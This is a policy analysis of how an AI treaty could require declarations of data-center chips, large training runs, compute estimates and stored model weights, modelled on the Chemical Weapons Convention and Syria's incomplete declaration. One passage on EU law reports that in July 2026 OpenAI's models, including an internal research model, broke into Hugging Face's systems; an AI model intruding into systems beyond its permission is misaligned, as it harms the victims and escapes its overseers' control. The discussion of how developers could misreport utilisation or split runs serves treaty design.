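If another 400 of the H100s were awaiting repair, they would still count towards the 94,700. Since the last report, the number of chips at Aldermoor has risen by 2.7 per cent, the power they need by about 6 per cent and their peak capacity by 12.7 per cent, so the chip count alone understates the growth in capacity.

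### Several buildings, one cluster

Existing laws and proposals differ on what counts as one data center. The EU treats a group of structures as one data center but requires a separate report for each physical location. On a campus with several data centers, the operator of each one files its own report. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that a survey proposed by the US Energy Information Administration would cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. A bill before the US Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), covers facilities on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". It does not define "otherwise connected", which could be read broadly to include any two data centers with a cable between them.

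None of these definitions depends on whether the chips can train a model together. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could allow several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each to carry out a large run. They would therefore mainly track chips and monitor data centers as a supplement. If Aldermoor divided its 100,000 chips among twenty sites, each would draw about 7 MW, well below the 50 MW threshold in the US bill.

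The Convention's thresholds for declaring a site apply to each site separately, so they offer little help with data centers that are linked to work as one cluster. Separate thresholds work for chemicals because two factories in different towns cannot easily operate as one. A treaty on computing could keep one declaration per site, since inspectors have to visit a particular place, but also require operators to declare every dedicated link to another site, with its bandwidth and the location of the other end. Operators would also declare their total number of chips across all sites, including sites too small to need their own declaration. If linked sites were in different countries, only the international body would receive all the declarations and be able to see that the sites formed a single cluster.

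### Adding up a country's chips

A state would compile its national total by adding up the chips on its territory, whoever owned them. A Norwegian data center that belonged to an American company would count towards Norway's total. Suppose Aldermoor's country has these chips on the day of the count:

| Holder | Chips | H100-equivalents, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Aldermoor | 100,000 H100 | 100,000 |
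| Another cloud provider | 40,000 A100 | 12,400 |
| Universities and small firms | 2,000 H100 | 2,000 |
| A distributor's warehouse | 6,000 B200 | 13,500 |
| National total | 148,000 | 127,900 |

The second provider has 27 per cent of the country's chips but less than 10 per cent of its capacity. The state should therefore report the number of chips of each model as well as the overall total. Universities and small firms may fall below the threshold members set for declaring a site, but their chips belong in the total, just as small traders' chemicals belong in the Convention's aggregate national data. The national authority might learn about these chips from sellers, without asking every laboratory to fill in a form.

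After the first year, the totals have to satisfy a simple equation:

chips at the end = chips at the start + made + imported − exported − destroyed

Sales between two domestic firms cancel out. If the country imported 20,000 chips, made, exported and destroyed none, and reported an increase of only 15,000, the national authority would have to find the other 5,000. Other states' export figures and the manufacturers' sales records would be a further check. The equation would not reveal chips missing from the first count, so the initial declaration would matter most and probably be the least reliable.

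### What data centers already disclose

Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to ask data centers about energy, mainly because of concern about electricity and water supplies.

| | EU reporting scheme | EIA survey | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 500 kW of installed IT equipment | 1 MW of IT design capacity | More than 50 MW, AI data centers only |
| Who reports to whom | Operator to a European database, sometimes through a national scheme | Data centers to the EIA | Operator to the Environmental Protection Agency |
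| Main contents | Owner, operator, location, floor area, energy, water, waste heat, IT equipment, data traffic | Energy use and related features of the site | Energy, water, pollution, electronic waste, noise and light |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 2024 | Proposed | In committee in both chambers |

Only the EU scheme is in operation. Under it, operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. Verizon (2026) has published its report on a colocation data center in France. The report lists the operator, a contact person, the municipality code, the date the site opened (July 2017) and the redundancy of its power and cooling. The installed IT equipment has a power demand of 764 kW, which would be enough for roughly 600 H100s, but the equipment could equally be ordinary web servers.

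The EU's figures also follow rules that would not suit a treaty. If installed power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. A site that ran at 70 MW for nine months and 140 MW for the other three would report 87.5 MW, well below its capacity at the end of the year. If an operator cannot determine how much equipment is installed, it may report what the building can support, which could be far more. *Energy Efficiency Directive* (EUDCA), a guide from the European data center industry's association, also lists IT equipment and data traffic among the required indicators. These roughly show how much equipment a site has and how busy its connections are, but not which AI chips it uses or what they compute.

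On 21 September 2026, the Commission published a *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (European Commission, 2026), which would add a public label. According to Linklaters, the label in the July draft grades energy and water efficiency from A to G, and the first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Data centers that support defence or civil protection are exempt. A treaty on dangerous AI could hardly make the same exception, since military programmes are among those other states would most want to know about.

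The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the September text before it could enter into force, according to *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026). That period ended in late November, unless either of them asked for more time. The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards, with a consultation ending on 14 December and a legislative proposal planned for the second quarter of 2027, according to *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (ManagEnergy, 2026). The draft label rules require a review by the end of 2028, which may consider indicators of equipment performance and some auditing of the reported data. Adding both would bring the scheme closer to what a treaty needs.

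The American survey is at an earlier stage. The EIA proposed it on 27 November 2026 and is taking comments until 26 January 2027 (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). It expects about 1,400 data centers to respond each year, starting in 2027, and would publish only aggregate results. Voltgrid News found no list of questions in the notice and no statement that answering would be compulsory, although the agency had told two senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The questions may resemble those in the agency's voluntary pilot studies, which covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, cooling and "server metrics" (EIA, 2026).

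The US bill is further from becoming law. Representative Don Beyer introduced the House version on 8 June 2026, and it was still with two committees in late November, according to *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate version on 9 June. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. Supporters could reintroduce the bill in the new House, where Democrats will have a majority. Barragán, its co-sponsor, sits on one of the committees that would consider it.

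The bill does not ask for a list of chips or a description of workloads either. However, operators would have to report "performance per watt" along with their electricity use and capacity, which could reveal more about computing than the bill's sponsors probably intended. The Environmental Protection Agency has yet to write the guidelines for this reporting. If it defined performance as peak FLOP/s, Aldermoor would report about 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s per watt. Anyone could multiply that by 140 MW to get about 10^20 FLOP/s.

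## Declaring large training runs, planned and completed

A register of chips gives a rough idea of what a developer could train, but not of what it has trained. A treaty would therefore also need developers to declare each large training run before and after it takes place. These declarations would correspond to the Convention's reports on anticipated and past activities.

Suppose Tarnfield, an invented developer, rents all of Aldermoor's 100,000 H100s to train a language model. Its two reports might look like this:

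| Field | Before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Aldermoor | Aldermoor |
| Chips in use, on average | 100,000 H100 | 96,000 H100 |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May 2027 | 1 March to 6 June 2027 |
| Chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour) | 216 million | 226 million |
| Utilisation | 40 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Size | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Starting point | No earlier model | No earlier model |
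| Purpose | General-purpose language model | General-purpose language model |
| Result | | One model, with a reference number |

The run took eight days longer than planned because some chips failed and the others ran a little slower. Its size didn't change because Tarnfield trained the same model on the same amount of text. Developers usually decide on the model and the amount of text in advance, so they should be able to forecast a run's size better than its end date.

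Declarations would need a set of codes for the purpose of a training run, like those for chemicals. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a starting point. They give examples of models too narrow to count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, including models that play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech.

### When to report

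Under the Convention's deadlines, Tarnfield's government would forecast the run by early November 2026 and report the result by the end of March 2028, almost ten months after the run ended. Chemical firms already struggle with the forecasts. The UK government (2025) concedes in its guidance that describing the coming year can be "an extremely difficult task". AI developers would probably find it no easier. If Tarnfield decided on the run in January 2027, the annual forecast would not include it, and the only warning would be the Convention's five-day notice, due on 24 February.

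The five-day notice would therefore be the main declaration for training runs. Five days is too short for inspectors to arrange a visit before the run starts, but they would have three months to visit while it was under way. A report on the completed run could follow within 30 days of its end, and the annual forecast could be reduced to a rough list of planned runs.

Tarnfield should also give five days' notice if it adds a site or makes the run much larger. At 40 per cent utilisation, Aldermoor performs 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP every five days, so even a short extension can add a lot of computation. Tarnfield could leave small overruns for the final report, as Schedule 3 producers can.

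### Two ways to count a run

The first method uses the hardware. For Tarnfield's plan, it gives:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The second uses the model and its data. A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, in the forward pass that produces a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters, in the backward pass, takes about four more. This gives:

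training run in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If Tarnfield's model has one trillion parameters and trains on 52 trillion tokens, the result is again 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Aldermoor can confirm the number of chips and the dates, but utilisation is harder to check. If Tarnfield claimed 12 per cent instead of 40, the total for the same 90 days would be 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the true figure. Low utilisation is not suspicious in itself, since slow memory or slow connections between chips can cause it, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a given workload could achieve as an open research problem.

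The second method avoids utilisation but depends on facts that only the developer has. Together they are a useful check, and a treaty could require both figures, with an explanation if they differ by more than an agreed margin. They can differ for honest reasons:

- Many large models are not dense. They send each token through only some of their parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, a developer who enters the full trillion overstates the run twentyfold.
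- Chips often repeat part of a calculation to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter to eight, so a count based on the hardware can be a third higher.
- The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text that the model reads at once. This is minor for short texts but can exceed everything else for texts of a million tokens.
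- Developers may train on the same text many times. One model in the Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times. Its developer has to enter 10 trillion tokens, not 61 billion.

The guidelines are wrong on the third point. They treat the formula as safe to use if a model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once, a test that practically every language model passes. The paper they cite, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), uses the model's width in this test instead of its parameter count. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, typically in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a model that reads a million tokens at once would fail.

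One of the Commission's own estimates also looks doubtful. The developer of a model with one billion parameters reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, and the Commission, assuming 50 per cent utilisation, estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the second method, a dense model of that size would have to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model for which the Commission gives a token count. The chips probably ran well below 50 per cent utilisation, which nobody could tell from the chip-hours alone.

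The guidelines let developers choose either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. Tarnfield could report 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for a run of anywhere between 2.2 and 4.0 × 10^26. That margin is reasonable for a forecast, but after the run the developer could use its logs to report a more accurate figure.

### Reinforcement learning and data from other models

After pretraining, the long first run on text, developers usually improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a program scores them. The developer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

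Writing an attempt uses only forward passes, so it requires about two operations per parameter for each token, while learning from it requires about six. Suppose Tarnfield's model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 2 trillion of them. The writing takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the learning 1.2 × 10^25. If Tarnfield applied the usual formula only to the tokens the model learned from, it would leave out more than half the computation.

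The European Commission treats pretraining and the developer's later work on a model as one lifecycle and wants a single running total of compute. The total should include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, which would seem to cover the attempts, though the guidelines don't mention them. It excludes compute used to train separate models that score the attempts. A treaty could do the same, so Tarnfield would add its reinforcement learning to the original declaration even if it did the work at another site. Because developers may keep improving a model for as long as people use it, Tarnfield could file an update whenever the total had grown by a tenth. The extra 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP would just reach that threshold.

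Synthetic data, which one model produces for another to learn from, can cost far more than the training itself. Suppose a developer uses a dense model with a trillion parameters to write 5 trillion tokens, and then trains a small model with 10 billion parameters on them:

| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Writing the data | 1 × 10^25 |
| Training the small model | 3 × 10^23 |

Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the compute used in the first step if the data are private. This includes compute spent on text it later discards, so if it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If the data are publicly accessible, it doesn't have to count this compute, because it may be impossible to tell the data from other public data. The small model in the example would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with private data and far below it with public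 data. A developer could avoid the threshold by publishing its data, but this would also give the data to its competitors.

The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train the larger model. That avoids counting the same run again for every small model that learns from the larger one, but it understates the compute behind the small model. The developer of the small model should therefore declare the run and name the larger model. If it bought the data from another company, it may not know how many parameters the larger model has. It could then declare the number of tokens, and its national authority could look for the parameter count in the other company's declarations.

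### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on much less data. The firm that does the fine-tuning should declare the run, since the original developer may not know about it. The firm would name the original model as the starting point and report only the new compute.

Declaration rules need a threshold for further training of an existing model. As a rough guide, the European Commission regards a firm as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Tarnfield's model, that is about 10^26 FLOP. Another company could therefore use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, nine times the amount that would trigger notification for a new model, without taking on a provider's duties.

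A firm that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure must instead use a third of the EU's general threshold. For the largest models, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the same fine-tuning run would be far above the limit. Tarnfield could therefore release other firms from the duty by publishing the size of its run. The Commission chose a relative limit because a given change takes more compute in a larger model. It expects few firms to reach the limit at present. For a treaty, a fixed amount of new compute would be simpler and would not depend on what the original developer chose to disclose.

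Many companies also let customers fine-tune a model remotely. The customer supplies the data, while the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, so the developer would probably have to declare the run.

### Experiments and abandoned runs

Before a large run, a developer tests its methods on many smaller ones. The European Commission excludes these experiments from a model's compute figure if they improve the model only through what people learn from them. This keeps the figure meaningful, but it could hide much of what a developer does with its chips. If Tarnfield ran 2,000 experiments of 5 × 10^21 FLOP each, the total would be 10^25 FLOP, although each run would be below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a report.

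Declaring every experiment would be pointless. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, partly to leave smaller activities alone. Tarnfield could instead report a quarterly total for all runs below the threshold, with the number of runs and the sites, similar to the Convention's national totals.

A developer might also split a large run into pieces that each look like an experiment. Two rules would prevent most of this. For a run that starts from existing weights, the developer would include the compute of the runs that produced them in the total. If a developer trained several models separately and then merged their weights, it would add up the compute for all of them, as the Commission already requires.

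Abandoned runs need a stricter rule than the Convention's for chemical firms that produce less than they forecast. If Tarnfield stopped after 30 days, it would already have performed 10^26 FLOP and would probably have a partly trained model that it could resume training later. It should file a final report stating the compute used and whether it had kept the weights. If another developer bought the weights and continued training, its declaration would include the 10^26 FLOP already performed.

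The same report would help if Tarnfield had to go back to an earlier saved version after a fault. Counting from the hardware includes the wasted days, which a count from the final model's data would miss. Tarnfield should keep the chips' activity logs in either case. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors visiting a data center would probably need such logs to detect an unauthorised run.

### Runs across several sites or countries

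If Tarnfield divided its run equally among four countries, each site would account for only 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Each national authority could then conclude that the run was below 10^26 FLOP, when the full run was about three times that size.

The developer is the only party sure to know the whole plan, so it should send its home country's national authority one declaration with the run's total and a line for each site. Each site's operator would report to its own national authority the chip-hours it supplied, using the same reference number. Two governments would then hold a record of the same event, as with a chemical export. This works only if the developer's home country has joined the treaty. If it hasn't, the country hosting the chips would have to make the declaration a condition of renting them.

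The members of a joint project should name one member to file the declaration. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider, though the consortium itself can be. A treaty could also make every member liable if none of them filed.

### Rules already on the books

Several laws already refer to the size of a training run, but most use it only to decide which developers have other duties.

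| Rule | Trigger | What developers report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP over the model's lifecycle | Estimated FLOP and how they calculated it | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Safety framework, facts about new models, serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
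| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's after amendments | Safety framework, serious incidents | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training plans, protection of weights, safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department proposal of 2024 | Run of more than 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months | Quarterly notice, then answers to detailed questions | Never made final |
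| US executive order of 2026 | Advanced hacking abilities | Access to the model before release | Voluntary |

#### The European Union

The EU comes closest to requiring an advance declaration. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate its total compute before pretraining starts. If it expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining the calculation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

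Developers can argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. They can cite expected or actual test results, but planned safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. Their duties continue while the Commission decides. If they fail to notify the Commission, it can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine them.

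Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their market access, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

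The EU notification would still lack basic facts that a treaty needs, since it must cover the size of the run but not the site, the chips or the dates. The Act also applies to models that developers place on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research or development. But the guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others.

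An unreleased model can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to such models too. A treaty could avoid this question by requiring developers to declare the training run, whatever they later did with the model.

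#### California and New York

California's law defines a frontier model by the amount of compute used to train it, but does not require developers to tell the state when they start a training run or how large it is. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers must publish some facts about it, such as its intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover unreleased models but do not have to describe the runs that produced them.

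New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Like California's law, it does not require advance notice of training runs. Neither law would give a US national authority much information for a training-run declaration.

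#### Federal policy

Federal rules once came much closer to this kind of declaration. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require reports from companies that were developing the largest models or intended to. In September 2024, after a pilot survey, the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly. Companies would notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months. The department would then send questions about the training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests, and companies would have 30 days to answer.

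A company that had reported a run would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to declare, unless it started another run. This is similar to the Convention's nil declarations for Schedule 2 sites. The six-month outlook would also have given the government a forecast. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

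In June 2026, Trump signed an order that relies on access to models instead. Developers may ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cybersecurity abilities. The order expressly rules out using the section on this process to create a mandatory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

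Officials completed the framework around the start of August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download. Executives told the newspaper that skipping the voluntary review would be risky. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework in October, so outsiders could not tell exactly which models it covered.

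The American government may now learn more about what a finished model can do than it would have under the 2024 proposal. But no general rule requires developers to report a training run in advance, and a developer that trains a model purely for internal use has no release for the government to review.

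## Declaring existing models and where their weights are stored

A treaty would need an initial declaration of existing models, because Tarnfield's reports on new training runs would not cover the models it trained before the treaty came into force. Those models will still work under any rules for new ones. People can also train them further, and nobody can check the total compute behind the result if the older model is not on record.

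### The precedent of weapons stocks

Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a new member 30 days to declare every chemical weapon that it owns or possesses, or that is on territory it controls, with the exact location and a detailed inventory. It must also declare any facility that has made chemical weapons since 1 January 1946, and any weapons it has sent or received since then.

By the end of 2024, eight states had declared a combined 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons and 417,833 unfilled munitions and other items, according to the OPCW. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023.

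The Convention requires declarations going back to 1946 because shells and production equipment can last for decades. A treaty on AI could go back only a few years. GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a starting date of 1 January 2020 would cover practically every model above a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Developers should also list the models they have deleted since that date, because a copy may survive in a backup or with a customer.

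The incentives would differ from those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, however. States must destroy the chemical weapons they declare, so a state that wants to keep some has a strong reason to leave them out. Most developers would declare a model so they could keep using it. If a treaty limited new training but allowed existing models, being on the register would be the best proof that a model was legal.

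### What the form would ask

Suppose Tarnfield finished an earlier model, T2, in 2025. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Tarnfield |
| End of training | 14 August 2025 |
| Parameters | 600 billion |
| Size of the run | 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated from parameters and tokens |
| Starting point | No earlier model |
| Versions in use | A chatbot and a coding assistant |
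| Other saved versions | 40, from various stages of training |
| Fine-tuned descendants | One at a bank; 3,100 small ones that customers made on Tarnfield's service |
| Hashes | One for each version in use |
| Who holds the weights | Tarnfield, two cloud providers, the bank and a defence ministry |
| Storage sites | 11, in six countries |
| Access | 85 people can copy the files |

Tarnfield may no longer have the activity logs for an old run, so the form should accept an estimate and a description of the method behind it. The estimate need not be very precise if the model is far above the threshold.

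Developers save a model many times during training in case something breaks. A version saved in the last week of training can be nearly as capable as the finished one, so Tarnfield should declare how many it has kept and where. Hashing all of them would add little. The same goes for the small descendants, most of which are add-on files that adjust the model slightly for one customer. The bank's version needs its own entry if the bank's further training exceeded the fine-tuning threshold.

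The access field covers people who can copy the whole weights file. It does not cover people who can only send questions to T2, of whom there may be millions.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct T2's weights from the hash, so Tarnfield can hand over the hash without revealing the model.

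It would work like this:

1. Tarnfield computes the hash of T2's weights and includes it in the initial declaration.
2. Two years later, an inspector asks to see T2. Tarnfield produces a file, and a computer that both sides trust calculates its hash. At 16-bit precision the file is 1.2 terabytes, so this takes ten minutes at two gigabytes a second.
3. The inspector compares the result with the register. If the two hashes match, the file is the one Tarnfield declared, down to the last bit.

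To cheat, Tarnfield would need to prepare two different files with the same hash, declare one and use the other. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 3 × 10^38 attempts with SHA-256, or roughly 100 billion years at 10^20 attempts a second. The main risk is a faster method, like those researchers used to produce such pairs for two older functions, MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017. A treaty could require hashes from two unrelated functions and let the international body replace either one.

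A match also proves that the file existed when Tarnfield submitted the hash. Tarnfield could therefore show that T2 predated a limit on new training, and could not pass off a model from 2028 as an old one.

A matching hash doesn't show how many copies of T2 exist, because a copy has the same hash as the original and copying leaves no mark on either file. It also doesn't show whether Tarnfield has another model that it never declared.

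A hash does not prove that the file is what the form claims, either. Tarnfield could register a weaker model, or even a file of random numbers, under T2's name. Inspectors could catch this by running the file when Tarnfield declares it and comparing its answers with those of the chatbot Tarnfield sells. They would have to allow for small differences, since a model's results can vary slightly with the hardware it runs on.

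The file on the disk may also differ from the one on the servers. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking this with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could then confirm that a developer deploys the weights and code they evaluated. Minimal versions should be available soon, but the chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

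If the hashes don't match, there may be an innocent reason. Operators often convert weights from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to save memory, which changes the hash but barely changes the model. Splitting the file differently among servers also changes the hash. Developers would need a standard file format for hashing and should register the converted versions they use. An inspector with an unregistered file could also compare its weights with T2's, because fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values. But this would require access to both sets of weights, which developers would resist much more than sharing a hash.

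### Copies that are hard to declare

Backups are the easiest case, but still awkward. Cloud storage services often keep several copies of a file, or spread pieces of it over several buildings, and Tarnfield may know only the region. The provider can supply the addresses. An encrypted backup is useless without the key, so whoever holds the key should declare it. Deleted files can survive in backups for months, so Tarnfield should not report T2 as deleted until the last backup has expired.

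Running a finished model for users, known as inference, creates far more copies. At 8-bit precision, T2 takes up 600 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves too little room for the users' conversations, so each copy needs two servers. If Tarnfield serves T2 on 32,000 H100s in six countries, it has 2,000 copies in memory. The number changes with demand, perhaps every hour.

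Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring all copies of a deployed model is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because inspectors have to know about all inference. They suggest using strong security to stop weights from leaving a data center and monitoring that data center closely. A list of sites would then stay accurate even if the number of copies at each site changed often.

Some customers run a model on their own machines. Tarnfield knows that it delivered T2 to the bank, but only the bank knows what happened to the file afterwards. Both should report, with the bank responsible for its own copies. The defence ministry is a harder case, because it may keep T2 on a secret network and refuse to list the sites. The Convention offers a partial precedent for declaring sensitive information to an international body without making it public. One of the eight states that declared chemical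 weapons asked the OPCW to keep its name confidential, and the organisation's public reports call it only "a State Party". Declaring military AI would still be harder, because that state was giving up its weapons and the ministry would be keeping its model.

The victim of a theft can report it but cannot say where the thief keeps the stolen weights. Tarnfield could give the date and the version taken, and the hash would help inspectors recognise an unaltered copy if they found one. If a foreign intelligence service took the weights, its government would have to admit the theft to declare them honestly, so nobody should count on such a declaration.

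A model with openly published weights needs only one entry, giving the hash and the date of publication. The international body could download the file and make the entry itself, even if the developer's country had not joined. Inspectors who found the file on an undeclared server would then know that it was a public model and would not need to investigate it further.

### Every copy or every custodian

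A treaty could require a record of each copy or only of each custodian, meaning the firm or government office that controls one or more copies. For T2, the two options compare as follows:

| | Every copy | Every custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | More than 2,000 | 5 |
| How often they change | Possibly every hour | When Tarnfield adds or drops a provider or customer |
| Who is responsible for a mistake | Often unclear | The custodian |
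| Copy that an employee makes in secret | Missing | Missing |

Listing every copy of a model's weights would achieve little. The list would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and inspectors would have to look for violations among thousands of harmless errors. Even a perfect count would not reveal a theft, because Tarnfield would still have as many copies as before.

Declaring custodians is the better choice, provided that each one also reports the sites where it keeps the weights. This makes someone answerable for every declared copy, and the reports can corroborate one another. For example, Tarnfield names the bank as a customer, and the bank names Tarnfield as its supplier. The Convention has a similar arrangement for weapons that one state abandoned in another. According to the OPCW, by the end of 2024 China had declared 153,677 such items left by Japan, and Japan had declared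 153,665. The totals differed by only 12, but the two governments were cooperating, and shells can't be copied as model weights can.

### Would the list help thieves?

A list of storage sites could also help a thief look for the one with the weakest security. The danger is greater than with chemical weapons because a thief doesn't have to visit the site or carry anything heavy. Someone could copy T2 in 16 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

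How much the list would help an attacker depends on what it contains. The locations of large data centers are rarely secret, and someone attacking over the internet needs a password or a software flaw more than a street address. The names of the 85 people who can copy the files would be much more valuable, as would a description of the security at each site. Both could stay at the company, where inspectors could read them. The national authority would hold the addresses, and the international body could receive only the hash, the custodians and the countries involved.

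The addresses are worth collecting even though a cheat would omit some. Inspectors need them to know where to go, and the list makes violations easier to prove. A custodian with T2 at an unlisted site has broken the rules, whatever it intended to do with the model. Without a list, inspectors who found the same file would have to show that the custodian was hiding it.

For the most sensitive sites, such as the ministry's, filing a hash is a compromise. The ministry would list its sites, add a long random number, and file only the hash of the result. If a dispute arose later, it would reveal the list and the number, and inspectors could check that they produced the same hash. The ministry therefore could not add a site after inspectors had found it. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely lists and testing each one against the hash. But nobody can use a list they can't see to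 plan inspections or check other reports, so filing only a hash would be a poor rule for ordinary cloud providers.

### How Syria's declaration came apart

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. The chemicals it declared left the country in 2014 to be destroyed abroad, and inspectors verified that all 27 of its declared production facilities had been destroyed, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

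But an OPCW team kept finding gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration. Under the team's questioning, Syria submitted 20 amendments, which added a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six more chemical warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions. The team had raised 26 issues since 2014, and 19 were still unresolved at the end of 2024. According to the OPCW, those 19 involved large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

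Even physical evidence did not always resolve a question. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian government research centre in Barzah. Syria had still not adequately explained it by their eleventh round of visits, in November 2024. In 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind three attacks in 2017 and to resolve the open issues with its declaration, but Syria did neither. The OPCW could establish that the declaration was incomplete, but it could not find most of what was missing.

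This changed after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in and gave them more than 7,500 pages of documents. The OPCW had information on more than 100 suspected locations besides the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Some evidence was already missing, including 75 undeclared cylinders from a location in the Aleppo area, whose disappearance the Syrian army was investigating.

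That month, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Hammoud (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency, in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, that the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta and the bombs of a type used in two attacks in 2017. Syria then amended its declaration again to add a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical for making nerve agents. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. Newsday (2026) reported that the OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights in July, five years after suspending them.

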